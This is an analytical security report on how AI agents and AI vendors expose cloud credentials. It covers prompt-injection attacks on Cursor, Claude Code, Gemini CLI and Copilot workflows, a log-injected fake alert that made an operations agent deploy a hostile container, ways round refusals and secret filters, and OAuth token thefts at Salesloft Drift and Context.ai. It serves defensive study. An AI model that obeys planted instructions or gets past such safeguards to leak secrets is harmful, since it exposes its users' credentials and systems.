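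BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes an attack by someone who already has a login to the company's AWS account. With a single permission, that person can read the credentials of any AgentCore execution role, "bypassing the agent, the model, and its guardrails". A junior developer with that permission could take on the role of the most powerful agent in the account. BeyondTrust found that AgentCore's runtime, code interpreter and browser all keep their execution role's credentials in the metadata service.

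Isolation from the internet offers only partial protection. Spcnet.it mentions an earlier BeyondTrust finding that code in the interpreter's sandbox could get around its isolation through DNS, the system that SalesBleed used to carry data out of Salesforce. In haitmg.pl's test, the sandbox could not look up the addresses of outside websites but could look up those of AWS's own services, including its file storage. If the role allowed it, code in the sandbox could also copy data to a place within AWS where the attacker could collect it.

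### Rogue Agent in Google's Dialogflow CX

In July 2026, the data security company Varonis published a comparable finding, which it called Rogue Agent, about Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots and voice assistants. Someone with one permission on a single agent could reach other agents in the same project. A project is the unit Google's customers use to group resources and grant access to them, so it corresponds roughly to an account and region in AgentCorruption.

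Zenity's attack needed only a public agent's chat window, while Rogue Agent required a permission inside the customer's Google project. Rogue Agent's likely attacker is therefore an employee, a contractor or someone who has stolen a login, which makes it closer to BeyondTrust's route through AWS than to Zenity's. Defences against prompt injection would not stop it, because the attacker doesn't have to manipulate a model.

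On either cloud, if the retailer hired an agency to maintain its customer chatbot, it would expect the agency to see only the one agent it had been given access to. Rogue Agent let people with limited access reach beyond a single agent, and AgentCorruption let members of the public do so. A company that can't confirm where its provider sets the access boundary can put sensitive agents in a separate project or account, though this adds administrative work.

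## Coding and operations agents that hold cloud keys

A coding agent often starts with keys to several providers, whereas an agent in AgentCore or Dialogflow CX starts with an identity in one cloud. A web developer needs to push code to GitHub, publish packages to a registry such as npm (the main public one for JavaScript) and deploy the application to a cloud such as AWS. The tools for these jobs usually keep their credentials in environment variables or in files in the developer's home directory, and a coding agent such as Cursor or Claude Code can often read both.

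The agent can also run commands, which makes its permissions much harder to list. A mail connector offers a fixed set of actions within a scope, but an agent with a command shell can do almost anything the developer could do at the keyboard. For example, it can use an AWS tool that is already logged in, even if nobody has connected AWS to the agent.

Build systems hold similar collections of keys. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs a "workflow" on a temporary machine (a runner) when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue or a pull request (a proposed code change). The runner receives a GitHub token for the job and any secrets the maintainers have stored for it, such as a key for an AI model or a registry. Many maintainers now use agents in these workflows to sort issues or review code. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September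 2026 roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's.

*Threat Research* from Okta, which sells identity management, found that the most common ways of authorising an agent expose highly privileged secrets. It also found that agents are causing a faster build-up of secrets that stay valid for long periods or are stored in several places.

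### A Jira ticket and a developer's keys

Zenity's AgentFlayer series, which included the attack on ChatGPT's Drive connector, also covered Cursor, a coding tool that developers can connect to Jira through an MCP server and ask to handle their tickets. Many companies automatically copy customer requests into Jira from a support service such as Zendesk, so an outsider without an account can create a Jira ticket by emailing the support address. Zenity describes this route, but its tests start from the Jira ticket.

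The first ticket asked for API keys from the code repository, and Cursor refused on security grounds. A reworded ticket got Cursor to search the repository and find a JWT, a signed token that programs use to prove an identity. Zenity's researcher could get the token out through a comment on the ticket or in the address of a web request. If the company copies Jira comments back to Zendesk, the attacker might receive the token as a reply.

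In the second test, the researcher targeted files outside the repository, putting dummy AWS keys where AWS's tools keep real ones. Cursor's External-File Protection was on but didn't stop the agent from reading external files. Cursor rejected several attempts before one worked, then found the keys and prepared a web request containing them. The researcher had turned off auto-run, which lets Cursor act without approval, so Cursor didn't send the request automatically. Zenity says it would have done so with auto-run on.

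Zenity reported the problem on June 27, 2025. Three days later Cursor called it "a known issue" and advised users to connect only MCP servers that access trusted content. This is hard to apply to Jira, because the company trusts the software but strangers write some of the text in it. Cursor also recommended an ignore file, which lists files the agent should not access. That advice was for secrets in a repository, but the AWS keys were in the developer's home directory.

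### Three agents that leaked secrets on GitHub

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. He developed two of the attacks with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. He called the method Comment and Control, because text on GitHub delivers the instructions to the agents and carries the secrets out. The details below come from ThreatCluster's copy of his post, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), and from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

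| Agent | Planted text | What leaked, and where | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, in a comment and the job's log | Rated it critical, blocked one command, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | A Gemini API key, in a public comment | Added warnings to the model's instructions, paid $1,337 |
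| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four GitHub and Copilot credentials, in a file added to a pull request | Called it a known architectural limitation, paid $500 |

The first two attacks can start as soon as the attacker posts. With Copilot, someone on the project has to assign the issue to the agent, but that person sees only a harmless request because GitHub's normal view hides the rest.

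Copilot had the strongest protection of the three. GitHub removed secrets from the environment where the agent's commands ran, scanned outgoing code for credentials, and blocked connections to unapproved sites. Guan got past all three defences because other processes on the same machine still held the secrets, the scanner didn't detect them in the form the agent had saved them, and the firewall allowed traffic to GitHub. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue without significant risk, then reopened it after he showed from Copilot's own code that the filter was meant to prevent this.

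Anthropic said its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That makes it unsuitable for open-source projects that take changes from strangers, though a team that reviews only its own staff's changes can accept the risk. GitHub reduces the exposure by withholding secrets, by default, from workflows triggered by pull requests from outsiders' forks. Some maintainers override that default because the agent needs a key to work.

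The fixes left most of the attack path in place. Guan told SecurityWeek that Gemini's agent still had the same tools, and that the attack on Claude should still work in principle with different instructions, though he hadn't tried to bypass the fix fully. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the companies published an advisory or a CVE number, so users of older versions had little reason to update.

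### How many workflows an outsider can hijack

The Johns Hopkins group then automated the search with a program described in *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The program works out which events start an agent, traces how an outsider's text enters the prompt, and tests which of the agent's tools work. It then rewrites the attack until it works or the tries run out. The researchers ran the program on private copies of public projects, with fake secrets.

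The paper reported that 4,174 of the 112,568 workflows it examined were hijackable. Many of these share the same component, so the number of separate flaws is much smaller. The affected projects included widely used ones such as Streamlit, Langflow and the main collection of example MCP servers. The paper details nine GitHub cases, all of which led to stolen credentials. Six of the nine already had warnings or similar defences in the prompt, and three of those six also restricted the agent's actions in code. The rewriting stage of the attack was also quick, with 90% of the workflows that reached it finishing within an hour.

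Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, confirmed far fewer, 496 out of 13,392. Both studies' rates are 3.7%, but that is a coincidence. Wang and Hou sampled only workflows with agents, while the Johns Hopkins sample contains workflows of every kind, so the Johns Hopkins rate among agent workflows must be higher. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the Johns Hopkins study also allows for attacks in which a maintainer unknowingly starts the agent. I'd use the lower number for a sense of scale, but I wouldn't use either to forecast how many projects will be attacked.

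Most of the models in the Johns Hopkins tests date from 2025, and Isbarov and colleagues say that newer ones increasingly resist instructions in the text of an issue or pull request. The team got around that resistance by using a configuration file that coding agents read for guidance on how to work in a repository. An outsider can add or change that file in a pull request, and the agent may load it as guidance from the project's owner before reviewing the change.

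Isbarov and colleagues ran real workflows in temporary repositories and repeated each attack five times. At least one serious attack succeeded against agents from each of the four providers they tested (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline). In Google's case, the researchers had changed the trigger to give the workflow access to secrets, which a careful maintainer might not do. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, the best of three existing simulators predicted only four. One successful attack took the job's GitHub token from a settings file where GitHub's standard checkout step had left it, and simulated test environments don't contain that file.

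There have been a small number of real attempts so far. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a November study of hidden text on GitHub aimed at AI systems, found 43 real attack texts, 44% of which tried to steal the agent's secrets. A search like this can miss attacks in visible text and those that attackers later deleted.

### A failed login that deployed a container

Operations agents watch running systems and repair them. They need permission to change production, and much of what they read comes from logs, which record whatever visitors send. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a lab version of this setup that Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, built around a fictional coffee shop.

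The shop's website ran on Amazon's service for Kubernetes, software that runs applications in isolated packages called containers. An agent built on Amazon Bedrock could read the site's logs and deploy new containers without human approval. The attacker sent a single login request with a false monitoring alert in place of the username. The login failed, as expected, and the system logged it. When the agent reviewed failed logins, it mistook the text for a genuine alert about a broken component and followed its repair plan by deploying a container the attacker had specified.

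That container had enough privileges to take over the machine it ran on. The researchers encrypted the shop's files and put a ransom note on its front page. The agent then noticed the outage and kept trying to repair the site. A program on the captured machine undid each repair for 20 minutes, then shut itself down as planned.

Straiker says the attack needs no prior access. That may understate what an attacker needs, because the deployment used the shop's own container image and the right section of its cluster, and an outsider would have to learn or guess both. Arrucha doesn't name a model or give a success rate. The lab shop had no rule against privileged containers. Kubernetes can enforce such a rule, which would have blocked this deployment even if the agent didn't detect the attack.

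Straiker told AWS about the work on August 17, 2026, a week before publishing, and reports no reply. It didn't ask for a fix because it blames the agent's configuration rather than Bedrock. Arrucha expects that a real attacker would go further than the demonstration did, taking the machine's role credentials from the metadata service, as in AgentCorruption, and encrypting the company's cloud storage.

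### Amazon Q: instructions inside the agent's own software

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's automated build system held a GitHub token with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used that token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

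Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) says the attacker submitted a pull request, and that the commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. This is consistent with AWS's bulletin if the pull request caused the build system to reveal its token, though the bulletin doesn't explain how the attacker got the token.

Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that the compromised version was distributed to nearly a million developers. That figure probably counts everyone who had the extension, and AWS gives no figure for the compromised version. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running and that the code had changed nothing in any customer's environment. AWS revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. It also told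 users to remove 1.84.0 because existing installations still contained the code.

The instructions arrived in an official update from a publisher the developer already trusted, so screening tickets and web pages for hidden instructions would not have helped. One change to the repository could reach every user.

Malicious project files can have a similar effect without any tampering at the vendor. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin AWS published in June, describes later flaws in the software behind Amazon Q. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it when asked, commands in its configuration files could run. SC Media reports that this could expose active cloud credentials, and that AWS released a patch on May 12, 22 days after learning of the problem.

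### From lost keys to a second provider

Losing a key and having someone use it are different events, and most of this research stops at the first.

| Case | Credentials lost | Use at another provider |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer on Cursor | A token from the repository; dummy AWS keys found but not sent | Not shown |
| Agents in GitHub workflows | GitHub tokens and keys for Anthropic and Google models | Not shown |
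| Straiker's operations agent | None; the attacker used the agent's own permissions | Not shown; the next step, into storage, would also be within AWS |
| Amazon Q | A GitHub token from AWS's build system | Shown on GitHub; the code failed before it could touch customers' clouds |

Of the four, only Amazon Q was a real intrusion, and the attacker didn't have to mislead a model to get the token. But in a February 2026 intrusion at Cline, which makes a coding agent, an injected instruction led to a stolen credential, which someone then used at a different service.

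Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the company set up Claude to sort new GitHub issues and let it run commands while processing any user's issue. The sorting job had few permissions and couldn't change the code, but it shared a cache of reusable build files with the nightly job that published Cline's software and held the publishing tokens. Someone who controlled the sorting job could plant files in the cache for the nightly job to load.

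The researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026, got no answer, and published it on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page then showed no active tokens, so staff believed they had finished. On February 17, someone used the npm token that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine.

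The post-mortem describes the injection only as a possibility, but other evidence suggests that an attacker carried it out. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the entry to a specific GitHub issue with instructions in its title. According to Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan says he tested only on a copy of the project, and that someone else found his test and used it to get the publishing credentials.

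The altered version stayed up for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Automated builds also download packages, so the number of affected people may be lower. Cline found no malicious code in the package and no theft of user data. The attack crossed between GitHub and npm, which are separate services with separate tokens, although GitHub has owned npm since 2020. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that searched thousands of developers' machines for cloud keys.

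Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an intrusion that reached a cloud after a compromised npm package installed a credential stealer called QuietVault on a developer's machine. Fixed Intel dates the wider campaign to August 2025 and says the stealer prompted AI command-line tools already on the machine to help it find keys. This reverses the order of a prompt injection, because the attacker was already running code on the machine before using the AI tools to search.

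The attackers used a stolen GitHub token to enter the company's repositories. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* reports that the company's AWS account trusted its GitHub workflows through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm a program's identity to another, and that the attackers used this trust to obtain temporary cloud credentials. Within 72 hours they had full administrator rights in AWS. They copied data from the company's storage and then destroyed it, according to Fixed Intel. The attack didn't require a permanent AWS key, because anyone who controlled the right workflow could request new temporary credentials.

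Mitiga (2026) describes a much faster version, in which the agent carries out the attack itself. In a fake job interview, the attacker gives a developer a repository with instructions hidden in the files a coding agent trusts by default. With auto-run on, the agent collected AWS credentials, explored the cloud account and sent data out in under two minutes. It also leaked a long-lived credential for the build system, which kept working after the workstation was cleaned. Mitiga's summary names no victim, so I count this as a demonstration.

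## Stolen access tokens at AI vendors: Salesloft Drift and Context.ai

Salesloft and Context.ai both offered AI products that customers had connected to their own accounts. In the breaches at the two companies, attackers used stolen credentials to get into customers' accounts directly through those connections. No investigator has reported a prompt injection in either case, but the breaches show how attackers can exploit an AI product's access without manipulating its model.

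Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Cloudflare, a network and security company, used it so that any visitor could contact it. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce to save these conversations in their sales teams' customer records, and some connected it to mail or other services. Salesloft stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

### From a GitHub account to the customers' tokens

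Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March through June 2025, downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. Mandiant's final summary dates the earliest activity to March 22. According to the summary, the attacker searched for secrets using GitHub personal access tokens, which developers use in place of a password, and copied secrets from environment variables. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

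Salesloft didn't explain how the attacker got into GitHub or moved from there to AWS, as CyberScoop pointed out at the time. Google's *M-Trends 2026*, a report on Mandiant's investigations, describes some 2025 cases in which attackers searched stolen code for keys that developers had left in it, used those keys to enter the company's cloud, and found refresh tokens for customers' integrations there. Salesloft's attacker probably did much the same, but the published findings don't confirm this.

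CyberScoop also noted that Salesloft hadn't said why the tokens were in the cloud environment. Part of the reason must be that Drift works even when nobody from the customer is logged in, so its servers must be able to fetch and use a token. Encryption protects tokens if a disk or backup is stolen, but it helps much less if an attacker controls the system that decrypts them. Any agent platform that stores tokens for its customers has the same problem.

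### Eleven days in customers' Salesforce accounts

The attacker started using the tokens around August 8, 2025, which was 139 days after the earliest activity that Mandiant found. Through August 18, the attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including records of customers, sales opportunities, users and support cases, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Google and Mandiant. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce, which received valid tokens from an approved application.

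Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud service where companies collect data for analysis. Salesloft found that the attacker had also run queries inside Salesforce to search support cases for known patterns of secrets.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the affected customers, has published a detailed record of the attack. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of August 12 and listed the kinds of records in it. Over the next two days they counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how the support team handled cases, and looked up Salesforce's request limits. They then stayed away for more than two days, apart from a short visit on August 16 to count the cases.

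On August 17 the attacker logged in from a new address and ran a bulk export that copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Twenty-four seconds later they deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

Support cases are a good place to look for keys because customers paste them in when they ask for help. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. The people who pasted those tokens had asked Cloudflare for help and might never have used Drift.

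On August 9 the attacker also used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift. Until Google confirmed the email access on August 28, Salesloft had been telling customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Elastic, a search and security software company, found that its Salesforce environment was untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one mailbox. Nobody had notified Elastic, which investigated because it knew it used Drift.

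Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected (The Hacker News, 2025). The number of victims is probably between these figures, since many companies never announce a breach and some of the 700 may have lost nothing.

### What happened to the harvested keys

If the attacker wanted keys, the Salesforce theft was preparation for a later attack. Cloudflare's logs contain one early sign of this. On August 9, three days before the break-in at Cloudflare, someone using one of the attacker's addresses tried to verify a Cloudflare customer's API token, but the test failed. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from but says it may have come from another Drift customer.

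The Drift theft may have led to two larger intrusions, but both connections are based on claims by ShinyHunters, a criminal group that says it carried out the theft.

Telus Digital, a Canadian company that runs call centres and other customer support for large businesses, confirmed a breach in March 2026. ShinyHunters said it found Telus's Google Cloud credentials in the data stolen through Salesloft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The group showed reporters samples of the stolen Telus records, which is good evidence that it had the data but doesn't show where it got the credentials. Telus Digital acknowledged only unauthorised access to "a limited number of systems" (Constantinescu, 2026, *Telus Digital data breach confirmed after ShinyHunters claims 1PB theft*), and reports from that month don't quote the company on how the attackers got in.

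The other case involves Gainsight, which makes software for looking after existing customers and was a victim of the Drift theft. In November 2025 someone used OAuth tokens belonging to Gainsight's Salesforce connector. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025). ShinyHunters claimed 285 and said it had gained access using secrets from Drift, according to Unit 42.

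Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, gives reasons to doubt this. Someone had emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens dating from October 2017 to August 2023. Only about 23% were still in Gainsight's systems by late November 2025, so the file had to be an old snapshot. The tokens' age makes the Drift explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a document or message stolen in 2025 could have contained an old copy. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* reports no trace of an active attacker in the company's logs, but those logs go back only one year.

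The Hacker News (2025) also notes that the attackers in both campaigns used software that identified itself to Salesforce by the same unusual name. This is weak evidence of a connection, because Google had published the name in August and anyone could have copied it.

Parameswaran's figures also suggest a problem with how the tokens were retired. If 23% of the 285 tokens, or about 66, remained at Gainsight, that is far fewer than the more than 200 potentially affected accounts Google counted. Unless most of those accounts were never exposed, Salesforce must still have been accepting tokens that Gainsight had replaced long before.

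According to these accounts, no victim or investigator has confirmed that any later intrusion came from the Drift keys. The breach at Telus Digital is confirmed, but how the attackers got in is not. Tokens were also confirmed to have been misused in the Gainsight case, though nobody has found their origin. Google's *M-Trends 2026* says Mandiant saw attackers in 2025 using machine credentials stolen in earlier operations, but it gives no count and doesn't tie the credentials to Drift.

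I think the zero reflects the limits of what people can trace. A company that finds a stranger using its AWS key can't easily tell that an employee pasted the key into another company's support ticket two years earlier.

### Cutting off Drift

The stolen OAuth tokens were easier to deal with than the harvested keys, because Salesloft and Salesforce could disable them centrally. They did so two days after the last known thefts.

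| Date in 2025 | Action |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke every active Drift access and refresh token; Salesforce removes Drift from its app store |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| August 28 | Google confirms that the attacker read mail; it revokes the Drift Email tokens and disables Drift's connection to Workspace |
| September 2 | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers |
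| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| September 7 | Salesforce restores Salesloft's other integrations but keeps Drift disabled |
| September 16 | Salesloft brings Drift back |

Salesforce also cut Drift's connections to Slack and to Pardot, its marketing product. As a precaution, it disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform too, although Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance there. Salesforce Ben reports that Salesforce reconnected the platform after Mandiant checked Salesloft's repairs. Until then, Salesloft's customers had to work from old copies of their Salesforce data.

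Salesloft's first instructions to customers were risky in hindsight. When it revoked the tokens on August 20, it asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce immediately. Reconnecting would have put new tokens into the system the attacker had just stolen the old ones from, before anyone had found the cause. Mandiant joined the investigation only in the last week of August, and its timeline of the intrusion runs until September 5, the day Drift went offline. Salesloft doesn't report that the attacker stole any of the new tokens, and Salesforce soon disabled the connection.

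Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens by replacing the keys that identified its own application, but it couldn't cancel API keys that other companies had issued. Customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to find those connections in Drift's settings and revoke the keys one service at a time.

Cloudflare could recognise and replace its own tokens in the exported records, but the support cases might also have held passwords and keys to systems it knew nothing about. So it told customers to treat anything they had ever shared in a support case as compromised. It also disconnected every outside application from its Salesforce account, issued new secrets for them, and began replacing these weekly.

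### Why Salesforce refused the token stolen from Okta

The attacker also had the token for Okta, an identity company that had connected Drift to Salesforce. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use that token, which failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept it only from approved network addresses and the attacker was connecting from somewhere else.

With this restriction, a copied token was no longer enough, because the thief couldn't easily send requests from Drift's network. Faking the sender's address doesn't help much, since the reply goes to the real owner of that address.

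The rule also requires the genuine application to connect predictably. Employees may log in from hotels, but a vendor's servers normally use a small, stable set of addresses. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), both vendors had published their address ranges before the attacks. Salesforce lets customers restrict a connected application to such a range, so any Drift customer could have set the same restriction there. The restriction also protected Okta from the Gainsight tokens a few months later, regardless of the tokens' age.

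Okta says many SaaS vendors don't offer this control. It also protects only against a thief working from outside the vendor. Drift's attacker had been inside Drift's AWS environment, and requests sent from there might have come from an approved address. That would have been riskier for the attacker, because Salesloft could have noticed the traffic. The addresses that investigators published belonged instead to rented servers and the anonymity network Tor. Okta, which sells products for this purpose, recommends also binding each token cryptographically to the application that requested it.

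Other companies had fewer connections, which limited their exposure without their having to detect the attack. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without linking it directly to Salesforce, so the attacker had no Sophos token to use there. Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

### From Context.ai into Vercel

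The breach of Vercel, a cloud platform that runs websites and applications for other companies, started at Context.ai, a much smaller AI vendor. A Vercel employee had connected a Context.ai tool to a Vercel account in Google Workspace, Google's package of mail, files and other office services.

In about February 2026, Lumma Stealer malware infected Context.ai, according to Trend Micro. The attackers obtained OAuth tokens for Context.ai's Google Workspace application. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), they took over a Vercel employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into a Vercel environment, where they listed customers' environment variables and decrypted some of them.

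Vercel doesn't explain how the attacker got from access through Context.ai to control of the whole Workspace account. An OAuth token that can read mail may be enough, even without the password, because many services send login codes and password resets by email. In Brave's test of the Comet browser, the agent fetched a login code from Gmail. Something similar may have happened at Vercel, but that is a guess.

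Vercel lets customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker read variables without that mark, which Vercel calls "non-sensitive" even though some were likely to contain secrets. Vercel told customers to replace any API keys, database credentials and signing keys they had stored without the mark, and warned that deleting a project or a Vercel account wouldn't disable the stolen keys.

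Vercel at first identified "a limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number more, but it did not publish a total. It also found some accounts with signs of compromise that appeared unrelated to this incident. GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket helped it confirm that nobody had tampered with the packages Vercel publishes on npm. The attacker could have used tampered packages to reach developers' machines, as happened at Cline on a smaller scale two months earlier. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026, 180 days after its first public notice.

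Vercel was probably not the only company exposed. It says the compromise of Context.ai's application potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations, and it published the application's identifier so other administrators could look for it. Vercel doesn't say in its bulletin how many of them the attacker pursued.

### Anodot and Snowflake

Another token theft became public the same month. Attackers broke into Anodot, whose software connects to its customers' cloud data, and stole authentication tokens. They tried the tokens at several cloud storage and SaaS vendors but stole data mostly from Snowflake customers, according to RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers*. Snowflake said the incident affected a small number of its customers and that its own systems were not breached.

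The video platform Vimeo confirmed that it had lost technical data, video titles and some email addresses this way. ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026) adds that ShinyHunters took credit and claimed to have reached Vimeo's data in both Google BigQuery and Snowflake.

| | Drift | Context.ai and Vercel | Anodot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | Salesloft's GitHub account, by an unknown route | Malware at Context.ai | Breach of Anodot |
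| Credential that carried the attack onward | OAuth tokens for customers' integrations | OAuth access to an employee's Google Workspace account | Authentication tokens for customers' integrations |
| Services crossed | GitHub, AWS, Salesforce, Google Workspace | Google Workspace, Vercel | Anodot, Snowflake |
| Confirmed | Export of Salesforce records, access to some mailboxes | Decryption of customers' environment variables | Theft of data from Snowflake customers |
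| Claimed or inferred | Entry to Telus Digital and Gainsight's customers with harvested keys | How the token led to control of the account; use of the exposed keys | Access to Vimeo's data in BigQuery |

### One agent's access or every customer's

An attacker who injects a prompt gets at most what one agent can reach. With ZombieAgent that was one person's mailbox, and with AgentCorruption it was one company's agents in one AWS region. To reach another company, the attacker has to place text in front of another agent, which may not comply. If one agent in ten complied, reaching 700 companies would require planting text at about 7,000. Drift's attacker broke into one vendor, got tokens for hundreds of companies, and used them without going through those companies' own filters, approval prompts or models.

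A token thief can also do more with each connection than someone who hijacks the agent. A hijacked agent has only the tools its developer gave it and uses them one request at a time. The Drift attacker could use the stolen token to call any Salesforce function it permitted, including a bulk export that a website chatbot has little reason to run. *M-Trends 2026* reports that Mandiant often found integrations with far broader permissions than their work required.

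Prompt injection also has some advantages over token theft for an attacker. Planting text takes little effort and is easy to automate, while the Drift attacker spent months inside Salesloft's systems. A flaw in a widely used agent can expose many companies, as the Johns Hopkins researchers showed when they found thousands of hijackable GitHub workflows that shared components. And Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off every customer's connection in a day because one vendor held all the Drift tokens, but nobody can do that for 700 agents that have each read a different hostile email.

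But that advantage ends once the attacker moves on to the customers' own secrets, and an AI vendor's customers often hold secrets for customers of their own. Cloudflare had API tokens in its support cases, Gainsight had tokens for hundreds of Salesforce accounts, and Vercel had the keys to the applications it hosted. The size of the first vendor is therefore a poor guide to how far a breach can spread. Context.ai had only hundreds of users, but one of them worked at Vercel, so a company that had never heard of Context.ai could have lost a database password.

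## Detecting an attack whose steps lie in different companies' logs

After an intrusion that crosses several companies' services, investigators have to collect evidence from each company, because each service logs only its own part. In a hypothetical example, a company runs a support agent on AWS, keeps customer tickets in Salesforce and internal documents in Microsoft's SharePoint, and exchanges files with customers through Google Drive. A stranger files a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee asks the agent to work through the queue, it reads the ticket, fetches a document from SharePoint and reads a database password stored in AWS. It then puts both in a Drive file and shares it with an outside address.

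### One attack in four logs

| Step | What the service's log can show | What the log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket read in Salesforce | The account, the time and the calling application | That the ticket contained instructions |
| Document fetched from SharePoint | The account, the document and the time | That a ticket prompted the search |
| Password read in AWS | The execution role, the name of the secret and the source address | Which employee's request the agent was handling |
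| File shared from Google Drive | The account, the file and the outside address | That the contents came from SharePoint and AWS |

As in the IdentityMesh scenarios, the agent had permission for every step, so an analyst reading any single log would find nothing wrong. Only the agent's own trace, which records the text the model received, the tools it requested and the results, shows why the agent acted. The stranger's instructions appear there just before the SharePoint search.

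Comparing the trace with AWS's log can also expose a stolen token, because the log would show a request for the password with no matching tool call in the trace. Investigators can start with these unmatched requests, though a background job or a gap in the trace can also produce them.

### The fields that connect the records

Joining these records requires seven fields: user, agent, session, tool call, token identifier, source address and time. The session identifier groups everything from one conversation, and the tool-call identifier links one request by the model to one entry in a service's log. The token identifier, which is a reference number and not the token itself, shows whether two actions used the same credential.

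Almost every log has the source address and the time, but these are the weakest fields for matching events across companies' logs. A hosted agent may send every user's requests from the same few addresses. At 100,000 sessions a day, about 70 begin every minute, so if the agent uses a shared account and an analyst knows only the minute of the SharePoint download, at least that many sessions could have caused it.

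### What the vendors' logs supplied in late 2026

When an employee uses an AgentCore agent, CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, by default shows a generic account such as "agentcore-bot" instead of the employee's name (Ellin, 2026, *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, on the blog of Teleport, which sells access-control software). Some developers instead have the agent take on the user's role. AWS warns that this "collapses the audit trail" and gives the agent all of the user's permissions for the whole session.

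Investigators can also easily miss tool calls. AgentCore Gateway connects agents to tools through MCP, but AWS logs those calls only if the customer turns the logging on and pays for it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* shows that the resulting events lack the standard AWS identity and instead carry details from the caller's sign-in token, including a user identifier. AWS recommends using a random identifier rather than an email address, which protects privacy but means investigators need a separate list to find out who the person is. Calls to the model may be missing too, because one of Bedrock's endpoints doesn't log them until the customer turns logging on, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*.

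When a vendor works in a customer's account through AWS's temporary delegated access, CloudTrail logs the vendor's AWS account number, according to AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025). The number identifies the vendor but not the agent or the session.

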